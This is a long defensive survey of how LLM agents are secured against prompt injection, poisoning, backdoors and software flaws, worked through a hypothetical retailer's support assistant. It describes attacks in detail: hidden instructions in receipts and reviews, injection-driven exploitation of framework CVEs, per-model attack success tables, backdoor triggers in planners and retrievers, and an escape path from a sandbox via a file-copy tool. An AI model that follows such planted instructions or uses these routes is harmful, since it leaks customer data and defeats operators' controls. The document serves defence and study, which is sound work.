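In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the privileged LLM writes the plan as a Python program, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter records which data went into each value and checks a security policy before every tool call. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

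### A refund request in CaMeL

Suppose an employee of the retailer asks a CaMeL assistant to refund the kettle in ticket 4821. The customer paid $40 but has uploaded an altered receipt that shows $400. The receipt also contains a hidden instruction to email the retailer's customer list to an outside address.

The privileged LLM sees the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. Before any software opens the ticket, it writes this plan:

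```
ticket = read_ticket(4821)
amount = quarantined_llm("What did the customer pay?", ticket.receipt)
refund(ticket.order_number, amount)
```

The interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with everyone who could have influenced it. When it computes a new value from two others, it combines their labels:

sources(f(x, y)) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

| Value | Contents | Sources |
|---|---|---|
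| ticket.order_number | 7003 | Retailer's order system |
| ticket.receipt | Altered receipt with a hidden instruction | Customer |
| amount | $400 | Employee (who asked the question), customer (who supplied the receipt) |

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined LLM. That model may well follow it and produce a strange answer, but it has no email tool, and the plan has no line that sends email.

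The plan does pass the false amount to the refund tool. The retailer's policy allows the tool to run only if the order number and the amount come entirely from employees or the retailer's own records. Before the tool runs, the interpreter finds that the amount came partly from the customer and blocks the call. The retailer pays no refund, and the employee gets an error message with the reason.

The same policy would refuse an honest receipt for $40, because a label records where a value came from and not whether it is correct. A better plan would take the amount from the order database:

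```
amount = look_up_order(ticket.order_number).price_paid
```

Every input to this line comes from the employee or the retailer's records, so the policy allows the $40 refund. If the plan had read the order number from the receipt, the price would have inherited the customer's label, because the customer could have chosen which order the software looked up.

Someone has to write these policies for every consequential tool. A policy can be as simple as checking a recipient. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of a change CaMeL can block. If the retailer's policy had checked only the order number, CaMeL would have followed the plan and paid out $400.

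### Labels for trust and secrecy

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a related system at Microsoft called FIDES. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. If a value depends on several pieces of data, it is trusted only if all of them are, and only people allowed to read every piece may read the result:

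readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, a customer and the support team may read the customer's order history, while the support and purchasing teams may read a supplier's contract. Only the support team may read a summary of both. If a deceived agent tries to email the summary to the customer, the software refuses because the customer is not one of the summary's permitted readers.

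FIDES can enforce two basic policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if its inputs are trusted. The second allows a call that sends data only if every recipient has permission to read that data. The second policy can't stop an attacker from triggering an action, but it limits what the action can reveal. Developers can also set a separate rule for each input to a tool. For example, an email tool might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body, which would let an employee forward a summary of web pages to a colleague.

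FIDES's planner chooses the next step after each tool result, as an ordinary agent does, whereas CaMeL writes the whole program at the start. FIDES stores results in variables hidden from the planner if they would make its context less trusted or more secret, and leaves other results visible. The retailer's planner could therefore read in a trusted order record that the order had not yet shipped, and cancel it instead of issuing a refund.

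The planner can also ask a quarantined LLM a question about a hidden variable and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which leaves no room for an attacker to insert a new instruction. A policy may therefore allow such an answer to influence a consequential action. However, a false answer can still do harm. If the question is whether a receipt justifies a refund, an attacker can get the refund by causing the model to wrongly answer yes.

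FIDES also doesn't prevent every indirect leak. Suppose the agent emails customers only when their accounts have a private fraud warning. The email's arrival reveals the warning even if the text doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues decided against blocking such leaks because that would essentially mean forbidding the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after it had used private data.

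### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

These controls can block legitimate work as well as attacks, so AgentDojo's measure of completed tasks matters as much as its attack success rate. In the latest version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL's guarantee covers control and data flow under the chosen policies and does not depend on recognising particular attacks.

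With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in the benchmark. Some attacks succeeded when Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, so hiding data from the planner was not enough to stop them all. With policies enforced on both, FIDES completed an average of 8% more tasks than a basic agent when using GPT-4o and 16% more when using o1, a model trained to reason at length. The basic agent did worse because untrusted data entered its context early, which led the policies to block many later tool calls. Without policy checks, the extra machinery reduced the number of tasks FIDES completed by 6.3%.

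The share of tasks a defended agent completes varies considerably with the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another system-level defence, DRIFT, with five models on three parts of AgentDojo. Without an attack, one pairing of model and defence completed 26% of the tasks and another completed 67%, although fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against both. In a separate test of CaMeL-style agents that work together, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the defence tended to reduce task completion less as models became more capable. This makes sense because a planner has to write a correct program for data it has never seen. The retailer should measure completion on its own tasks with the model it intends to use.

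False data is harder to defend against than injected instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that false-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence. CaMeL without policies, which keeps untrusted text away from the planner, reduced this to 25.0%. Adding ordinary policies reduced it to 23.1%, and a strict mode that also tracked indirect effects of untrusted data reduced it to 0%. The 0% result depended on precise policies, which according to the paper are much harder to write for real systems.

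### Tasks that require reading first

A fixed plan works only for tasks in which the same actions are right whatever the documents contain. Costa and colleagues call these tasks data independent. Reading three emails and sending a summary to a colleague is one example, because the steps don't depend on what the emails contain.

In a data-dependent task, the agent must read some data before it can choose its actions. Costa and colleagues give the example of completing today's items in a to-do app. The retailer's agent might have to follow a supplier's recall notice, and one notice may require refunds while another requires replacement parts. A planner that can't read the notice can't choose which tools to call. If it does read the notice, its context becomes untrusted, and the policy then blocks refunds and orders.

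No labelling system can safely let an agent follow every instruction in a stranger's document, so each of the retailer's workarounds gives up some flexibility or security. The retailer can have a quarantined LLM choose among a few prepared responses, though the notice could lead it to choose the wrong one. It can ask an employee to approve the actions. Or it can label notices from that supplier as trusted, but then anyone who takes over the supplier's account can direct the agent.

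### What the designs take on trust

According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems assume that the user, the planner's LLM and the tools are all trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable when an employee asks for help with a stranger's receipt, but not for the retailer's public assistant, where the user may be the attacker. A customer there can ask the planner directly for a harmful plan, so the limits in the refund tool matter more than the separation of models.

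*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes context minimisation, a partial defence against hostile users. If a customer asks for a price and adds instructions to offer a large discount, the model first turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the customer's message before the model writes a reply from the query's results. The added instructions can therefore affect the reply only through the query, which needs its own restrictions.

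The planner may also have a backdoor. CaMeL's separation keeps a trigger in an uploaded receipt from reaching the planner. It can't do this for a trigger in the employee's own request, and the most effective backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted used ordinary text of that kind as triggers. The plan could then contain the attacker's action from the start. A refund cap would still apply, but a policy that treats the planner's choices as trusted would allow that action.

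Trust can also be lost between agents that are each secure on their own. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got data on job applicants from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. All three used CaMeL, with no extra security policies. The user asked the system to send the summary to a colleague, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

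The planners of the coordinating and database agents never read the instruction. The coordinating agent then put the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

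The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Even the 0.2% figure could be falsely reassuring, since the attack on the applicant data shows that an attacker can target the handoff between agents. A fixed list of permitted email recipients would also have stopped that attack, because it doesn't depend on labels that can get lost.

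### Permitted actions and false answers

All of these controls govern actions and the movement of data. Like the refund cap, they don't protect a customer from a false answer about the return period. If the answer comes from a poisoned help page, the plan is still correct and no private data leaves the system, so every policy check passes.

FIDES normally doesn't check replies, because Costa and colleagues treat them as having no consequences, but a developer can apply policies to them. The retailer could use the labels to require that answers about returns draw only on official pages, though an error on one of those pages would still get through.

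OWASP's incident data suggests this gap matters. Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, and the combined ranking placed it seventh. Many of those incidents may have been ordinary model errors with no attacker involved, but the controls would miss a deliberate falsehood in the same way. A false answer can also lead to an action outside the system. If an employee reads that the return period is 60 days and approves a late refund by hand, the software would allow the payment because an authorised person made it with the proper tool.

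## Security flaws in the framework code and its dependencies

Refund caps, permission checks and CaMeL's policies run as ordinary software. An attacker who can run code inside the retailer's framework can skip them, read the credentials for every tool and issue refunds directly, so the framework needs the same protection against programming flaws as any other web application.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) argues that a model usually gives attackers a new route to old flaws of this kind rather than creating new ones. Its example is a plug-in that lets AI coding assistants run commands on Amazon's cloud (CVE-2025-5277). The plug-in joined text into commands unsafely, but it often ran on a developer's own computer, where outsiders couldn't reach it directly. An attacker only has to plant an instruction in a file that the assistant will read,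 and the assistant then passes the attacker's text to the plug-in.

The model can also translate plain English into database commands. If a customer asks for everything in the user table, the model may write the command to retrieve it. A filter that searches customers' messages for database commands would miss this request because the message doesn't contain one.

### Passing model output to an interpreter

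An interpreter is a program that runs text as commands. Databases interpret SQL, browsers interpret HTML, and Python interprets code. If an application builds a command from a model's output, anyone who can influence the model can influence the command.

Langflow, a tool for building agents, had a flaw of this kind in a component that answers questions about CSV files. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the component had `allow_dangerous_code` permanently switched on. This gave the model a tool that runs Python on the server, so a successful prompt injection could run any command there. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

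The retailer's assistant doesn't need to run Python to look up an order. The model can return a typed output, meaning a value of a fixed kind such as a whole number, and ordinary code can do the rest:

```
order_id = require_integer(model_output["order_id"])
database.run(
    "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
    order_id, session.customer_id)
```

This is a parameterised query, the standard protection against SQL injection. It also prevents errors for customers with names like O'Brien, because the apostrophe can break a query built by joining pieces of text.

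Without the condition on `customer_id`, the query would resist SQL injection but still reveal other people's orders. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public chatbot that gave customers' email and delivery addresses to anyone who supplied an order number, and the numbers were easy to guess.

Parameterised queries are not enough when the model writes the whole query, because the command itself then comes from the model. This might happen if employees want to ask open-ended questions about sales. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a program that analyses each query's structure and rejects destructive operations.

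Applications that display model output in a browser need similar care. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that DeepSeek's chat page rendered HTML from the model, so a script in a reply could run and read the user's login token. An application can prevent this by encoding the reply so that the browser displays any script as text instead of running it. A program that only reads structured text can also be vulnerable. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain-Core package* lists a 2024 flaw that left the XML reader in LangChain, a widely used orchestration framework, vulnerable to inputs that expand enormously when processed.

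### Rules in the prompt and checks in code

Developers sometimes try to prevent these attacks by telling the model which outputs are forbidden. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this approach on TicketOracle, a concert assistant they built with a deliberate flaw. Its model has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. The tool can reach an administrative interface that accepts connections only from its own server, because the tool runs on that server too.

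In four direct attacks, a user asked the assistant to check whether an internal service was running, read private user records, delete a record, or trigger an action that returned no visible result. In the indirect attack, a concert review contained an instruction to fetch private records, and an innocent user later asked about the concert.

The researchers ran each attack ten times on seven models in April 2026. They then added prompt rules that listed the permitted addresses and events and told the model to refuse anything else. The rules stopped all four direct attacks on every model. The table shows how many attempts succeeded in the other tests.

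| Model | Check service, no rules | Read records, no rules | Delete record, no rules | Invisible action, no rules | Indirect, no rules | Indirect, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
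| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the rules strengthened the indirect attack on Llama. The evidence for that is weak because they also changed the attack. The review in the second test claimed that the list of permitted addresses had been extended, and that wording may explain the rise from six to ten. Still, the result shows that a planted review could override an explicit list.

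The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. A model with a true failure rate of 26% would have about a 5% chance of resisting ten independent attempts. These attempts weren't independent, because each set of ten took place in one conversation. Claude's refusals became shorter as the attempts went on, which suggests that earlier exchanges affected later ones. The researchers also didn't refine their prompts to defeat the models that resisted.

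A check in the application's code doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. For TicketOracle, the model could supply only the name of an event:

```
event_id = model_output["event_id"]
if event_id not in known_events:
    reject_request()
data = fetch(EVENTS_ADDRESS + event_id)
```

A malicious review could still make the model look up the wrong concert, but it couldn't send the tool to the administrative interface, because the model no longer supplies the address. The tool must also refuse redirects to other sites. Firewall rules can block connections to internal services as a second barrier, and the administrative interface should require a login even for requests from its own server. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend these measures but didn't test them, so the argument for them is based on how they work.

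### Checks and sandboxes with gaps

A check in code helps only if it covers every dangerous input. Microsoft (2026) found a gap in Semantic Kernel, its own framework for building agents. When a model searched a certain kind of database for hotels in Paris, for example, the framework inserted the city into a line of Python and ran it as a filter.

The developers had foreseen the danger, so their code blocked a list of names and removed Python's built-in functions before running the filter. Microsoft's researchers got around this by reaching dangerous functions through names that weren't on the list. The fix, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, mainly uses an allowlist that permits simple operations such as comparisons and arithmetic, approved functions, and little else.

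An allowlist is safer because it blocks any operation the developers forgot to list. Comparing the city with each record directly would be safer still, since the framework would never turn the model's output into code.

Applications that need to run code written by a model should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the main server's files or credentials. Semantic Kernel offered one, but its developers had accidentally included a function for copying files out of the sandbox among the model's tools. The model could choose where on the server to save a file, including a folder whose programs start automatically when someone logs in. A successful prompt injection could therefore create a malicious program in the sandbox and copy it to that folder.

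Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools in version 1.71.0 of the .NET package and added an optional check on file locations. The retailer can look for similar mistakes by printing the list of tools its framework sends to the model and comparing it with the intended list.

### Loading saved objects and model files

Programs often serialise objects, saving them from memory as text or bytes, and rebuild them later. Rebuilding is risky if the saved data can make the program do more than restore values.

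MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) records a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-68664, with a severity of 9.3. LangChain uses a reserved key to mark its own objects when it saves them. The attack worked in four steps:

1. An attacker used prompt injection to get data with the reserved key into a model's response, for instance in the extra fields that accompany the text.
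2. LangChain saved the response without marking that data as ordinary content.
3. LangChain loaded the response again and mistook the data for one of its own objects.
4. The loader rebuilt the object as the attacker had specified.

The object could be a request for a secret, and the loader would fill it in from the server's environment variables, where companies often keep passwords. It could also be one of LangChain's own components, some of which contact other computers or change files as soon as a program creates them. According to LangChain's advisory, republished by Corgea, some streaming and message history functions save and reload data internally. A developer could therefore be exposed without writing any code to load a file.

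The repaired versions mark such data as ordinary content, rebuild only approved types of object, no longer read secrets by default, and block a kind of template that can run code. In May 2026, another release fixed a related loading flaw and a way to bypass the first repair. GitLab notes that the later flaw was unlikely to affect applications that convert each incoming message to a fixed form, such as plain text, before passing it to LangChain.

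Model files carry a similar risk. Many older ones use pickle, a Python format that can include commands that run when the file is loaded. An attacker can put a malicious command in such a file. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of them.

A safe format for the weights doesn't secure everything that comes with a model. Natanzi and Tang recommend sandboxed loaders and signed files. The retailer could load a new model on a machine with no credentials or internet access, and refuse any model that can't run without its publisher's code.

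To sign a file, the publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. This check would expose a file replaced by someone who had broken into the download site, but not one replaced by someone who had stolen the key. It also can't show whether the original publisher trained a backdoor into the weights.

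### Compromised packages

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets applications call models from many companies through one interface, so it often has access to several sets of credentials. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) traces the attack to an upload token stolen through a compromised copy of Trivy, which LiteLLM used to scan its own software for security problems.

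The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials and private keys, sent them to the attackers and installed a program to keep their access. It ran when an application imported LiteLLM. FutureSearch (2026) discovered that one version also contained a start-up file. NHS Digital warns that this file could run the code whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Removing the package was therefore not enough, and OSV advises anyone who installed and ran it to replace every credential it could have reached and to inspect the machine.

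NHS Digital reports that PyPI blocked the packages about three hours after the first upload, but LiteLLM's Dholakia and Jaff say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. A company checking its installation logs should assume the longer period. The figure in the title of the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) comes from an AI-generated summary and needs confirmation.

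The usual defence is pinning, which means installing only chosen versions of dependencies instead of the newest ones. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice that quotes LiteLLM, says that users of the official Docker image (a ready-made installation) were safe because it used pinned dependencies. But a version number doesn't identify an exact file, so *Your AI Gateway Got Owned* (2026) recommends pinning the hash of the file that the company has checked. PyPI has also made old versions harder to tamper with by rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026).

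Neither kind of pinning helps a company that pins a malicious version. Willison suggests waiting a few days before installing any new release, so that someone else has time to discover an attack. One day would have been enough in March. This relies on other people installing the release early or inspecting it, and it would not catch malicious code that stayed hidden for months.

Package developers can adopt PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which removes the long-lived upload tokens that attackers can steal. According to Akamai, Telnyx did this in response to an attack that compromised its package a few days after LiteLLM's. Developers can also publish attestations, which are signed records that a package came from particular source code and a particular release system. A package uploaded with a stolen token should lack a valid attestation.

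That protection fails if the attacker controls the release system itself. In *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026), LiteLLM reports that this happened on 21 October 2026, when attackers used its release system to publish another malicious version, 1.107.0, on both PyPI and the Docker registry. An attestation from that system could have looked genuine, and installing through Docker, which had been safe in March, no longer was.

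With fewer packages installed, the retailer depends on the security of fewer companies. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install that package.

### An inventory of components

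When a new flaw becomes public, the retailer needs to find out quickly whether it uses the faulty component. The retailer can check a software bill of materials, which lists every package in an application and its version. The list should include packages that other packages install, because the retailer may be running LiteLLM without having chosen it. It should also cover models, adapters, tokenizers and plug-ins.

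| Component | Date public | Affected versions | Severity | Repaired version | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow's CSV component | 25 February 2026 | Before 1.8.0 | 9.8 | 1.8.0 | NVD, INCIBE |
| LangChain's saving functions | 23 December 2025 | Before 0.3.81; 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5 | 9.3 | 0.3.81 or 1.2.5 | MITRE |
| LiteLLM, March compromise | 24 March 2026 | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | No score | 1.83.0 | OSV |

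LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes version 1.83.0 as clean and produced by a rebuilt release system. The LangChain versions in the table fix only the December flaw. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) lists 1.3.3 as the first 1.x version to fix the May flaw.

Whether an application is vulnerable can depend on its configuration as well as its version. The Semantic Kernel search flaw, for instance, affected only agents that used one type of database with its default search settings. The inventory should therefore include important settings. It should also record when the retailer installed each version, because an update doesn't undo an earlier attack. Microsoft advises companies to search their logs for suspicious activity during the entire period a vulnerable version was running.

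Installing updates quickly conflicts with the advice to wait before installing new releases. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes another severe Langflow flaw, added to the database on 20 March 2026. Five days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it as a flaw attackers were already using, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017*. A company that waited a week to install every update could have left its server open throughout those five days. The retailer should make an exception for urgent security fixes and check those releases itself before installing them.

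### Why filtering data doesn't repair the code

That Langflow flaw let anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-3248* describes an earlier flaw with the same effect in versions before 1.3.0. In May 2025, CISA listed it as exploited. Neither attack needed to involve a model, a prompt or a retrieved passage, so even perfect filters on the retailer's training data and knowledge base would not have stopped them.

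The LiteLLM malware likewise ran as part of the application's own software. It could steal the credentials before the assistant answered its first customer, and voting among passages or checking the model for backdoors would not have prevented the theft.

Filters can make some of the other attacks rarer. If a filter removes a malicious review before the model reads it, the model won't pass the review's instruction to a faulty tool. But the tool still has the flaw, and an attacker can try again with different wording, a direct message or a file the filter doesn't cover. Repairing the tool prevents all of these attempts from exploiting that flaw.

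## Which threats each layer leaves uncovered

A defence can stop an attack only if it handles the text, file or code that carries the attack. A ticket filter does not check uploaded receipts, and a refund cap has no effect on what the assistant tells customers. Four attacks on the retailer's assistant, each entering at a different point, show these gaps.

### Four attacks on the support assistant

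Suppose a customer files tickets that teach the retailer's assistant to approve forbidden refunds whenever a certain phrase appears. A filter on the ticket data might stop this backdoor, because it processes every poisoned example. The filters that Draganov and colleagues tested caught every example of a backdoor with a strange trigger word, but the best detector in Furukawa and Oprea's tests missed about 61% of poisoned data that looked useful. The retailer can also scan the finished model. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence.

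Once the assistant is running, the trigger phrase arrives in a customer's message, so checks on documents miss it. Voting among passages doesn't help either, because the model answers the same message once for each passage, and the trigger phrase can corrupt every vote. The refund cap still limits how much money the attacker can take.

Suppose someone adds a page to the knowledge base that gives the return period as 60 days instead of 30. Training-stage defences can't catch it because they were applied before the page existed. Admission rules stop it if it comes from a customer, but not if the attacker has taken over an employee's account. A filter on retrieved passages will probably miss it, since TrustRAG's clustering detected single poisoned passages with an F1 score of only 0.031. Voting across the retrieved pages works if more of them give the true period than the false one. The refund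 tool can refuse a late refund by checking the purchase date in the order records, but the customer will already have received the false answer.

Several defences can block a hidden instruction in an uploaded warranty form that tells the assistant to email out private files. The model's supplier may have trained it to ignore such instructions. Reading the text from an image of the page removes invisible words, and a scanner may recognise the command. If the instruction still reaches the model, RobustRAG limits its effect to the answer generated from one passage. An email tool that can send only to the address on the customer's account prevents the theft even if the model follows the instruction.

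The last attacker uses a flaw like the one in Langflow to run code on the server without logging in. Only patching the software or blocking access to the server will stop this attack. A refund cap inside the same program would fail, but it would still hold if a separate payment service enforced it with its own credentials.

The table summarises these cases. "Not covered" means the defence never handles whatever carries the attack, and "may stop it" does not indicate how often the defence succeeds. The model supplier trains and distributes the general model, the application builder fine-tunes it and writes the software around it, and the operator runs the finished assistant. The retailer is both builder and operator, but a shop that buys a ready-made assistant would be only the operator.

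| Layer | Who controls it | Backdoor in tickets | False refund policy | Hidden instruction in upload | Framework flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filters | Model supplier | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Training to ignore injected instructions | Mainly model supplier | Not covered | Not covered | May stop it | Not covered |
| Ticket filters and limits per source | Application builder | May stop it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
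| Scans of the finished model | Anyone with the weights | May stop it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Document admission and permissions | Operator | Limits what it can leak | May stop it | May stop it | Not covered |
| Filters on retrieved passages | Application builder | Not covered | Handles it but often misses it | May stop it | Not covered |
| Voting among passages | Application builder | Not covered | May stop it if true passages outnumber false ones | May stop it if honest passages outnumber malicious ones | Not covered |
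| Limits on tools and data flow | Builder writes them, operator configures them | Limits the damage | Limits refunds, not false answers | May stop harmful actions | Limits the damage only if enforced outside the framework |
| Software repairs and pinned packages | Builder and operator | Not covered | Not covered | Removes any software flaw it relies on | May stop it |

Pretraining filters cover none of the four attacks because all four enter after pretraining. They matter for backdoors in the downloaded model, which the retailer cannot filter out itself. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues) divides defenses similarly, with data cleaning and provenance in the early stages and input filtering and output moderation at deployment.

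As the column on control shows, a company that is only an operator can vet documents, restrict tools and install updates, but it never sees the tickets or other examples used to train the model. If that data contains a backdoor, the operator can usually only limit the damage or ask the builder for evidence that someone checked the data.

### Removed knowledge can return through documents

The table doesn't account for how other stages affect each defence. Several experiments show that a defence can work at its own stage but lose its effect at a later one.

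In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used biology questions that experts consider related to the dangerous material. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it labeled safe. The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

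The filtering worked very well at its own stage. The filtered models had little knowledge of the target topics and did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on 300 million tokens, meant to restore the missing knowledge. Earlier defences, applied after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

To test what happens when documents supply the knowledge, the researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each model answered them once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they could read the facts they had never learned in training.

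A second technique, circuit breaking, closed some of this gap. It trains small adapters so that harmful text produces internal activations at right angles to its usual ones, while activations for harmless text stay the same. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving the correct answer even when it was in the prompt. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

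The multiple-choice questions may not reflect how useful a model would be to someone planning an attack. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without a model. They suggest that a provider could make use of the gap by training a model without dual-use knowledge, keeping that knowledge in a separate database, and connecting the two only for trusted users. The model's ability to use the knowledge would then depend on the database's permissions, which the operator controls, as well as the supplier's filter.

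Filtering pretraining data seems less effective against bad behaviour than against factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues review studies in which removing toxic text from pretraining sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can emerge without such documents.

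### Safe models with safe documents

Model suppliers usually test safety by sending a model harmful requests and counting how often it refuses. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether those results hold after a builder adds retrieval. It put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. Another model judged whether each answer was safe.

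Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, with large increases in unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, but only 5.3% of the sets of retrieved paragraphs included a harmful answer. For Llama 3 8B, the total breaks down as

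P(unsafe) = P(safe documents) × P(unsafe | safe documents) + P(unsafe documents) × P(unsafe | unsafe documents)
= 0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315 ≈ 0.092

Unsafe documents made an unsafe answer about four times as likely, but they were so rare that 82% of the unsafe answers came from safe documents.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous information that was not in the documents, although the prompt told it to use only them. The researchers suspect that safety training covers requests that come without documents and carries over poorly to summarising sources. Adding even a single document changed some models' behaviour.

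The effect varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without documents to 0.7% with safe ones. Gemma 7B appeared to become slightly safer, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, so it may have been bad at using the documents. These models date from 2023 and 2024.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) repeated the test with more control over the documents. They wrote harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer and gave five models either no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated documents. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question, so a lower figure is better.

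| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Documents that contained the answer made every model much less safe. Documents on the same topic that lacked the answer clearly affected only Qwen, whose answers automated judges rated as harmful more often than when it had no documents. For example, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given related ones, it noted that they lacked the answer and then supplied one from memory. Unrelated documents produced the safest results, partly because the models replied that they couldn't find the information.

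These results make the effect of safe documents look less general than it did in the earlier study. Part of the difference may be that An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed it was, so some partly harmful documents may have counted as safe. The two studies also used different models and questions. Both support the conclusion that testing a model's safety without retrieval is a poor guide to its safety with retrieval.

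An and colleagues found that prompts optimised to break a model's rules when it had no retrieved documents often stopped working once retrieval was turned on. The builder therefore has to test the assembled application with its own documents, because the supplier can't.

### Honest documents and a dishonest component

Checks on the knowledge base are meant to ensure that the assistant reads trustworthy documents. They don't protect a retailer whose retriever or language model has a backdoor.

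*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies a retriever that a company downloads from a public site and runs over its own documents. The attacker never touches those documents or the language model. An agent uses the retriever to search repeatedly, choosing each new query based on what it has just read. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

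On questions without the trigger, the backdoored retrievers changed the average score by at most 1.92 points, so an ordinary quality test would probably not expose them. Adding the trigger lowered the score by 18.8 to 30.9 points because the retriever returned irrelevant passages instead of useful ones. The trigger could be a common word such as "author". On 90 unaltered questions containing that word, scores were 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers.

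Another version promoted one existing document, an article about Pavia Cathedral. For at least 99.8% of triggered questions, the article was in the top three results of every search, even as the agent changed its queries. A third version returned passages that kept the agent searching. At its strongest, it raised the average number of searches by 78% to 88% and made the answers worse.

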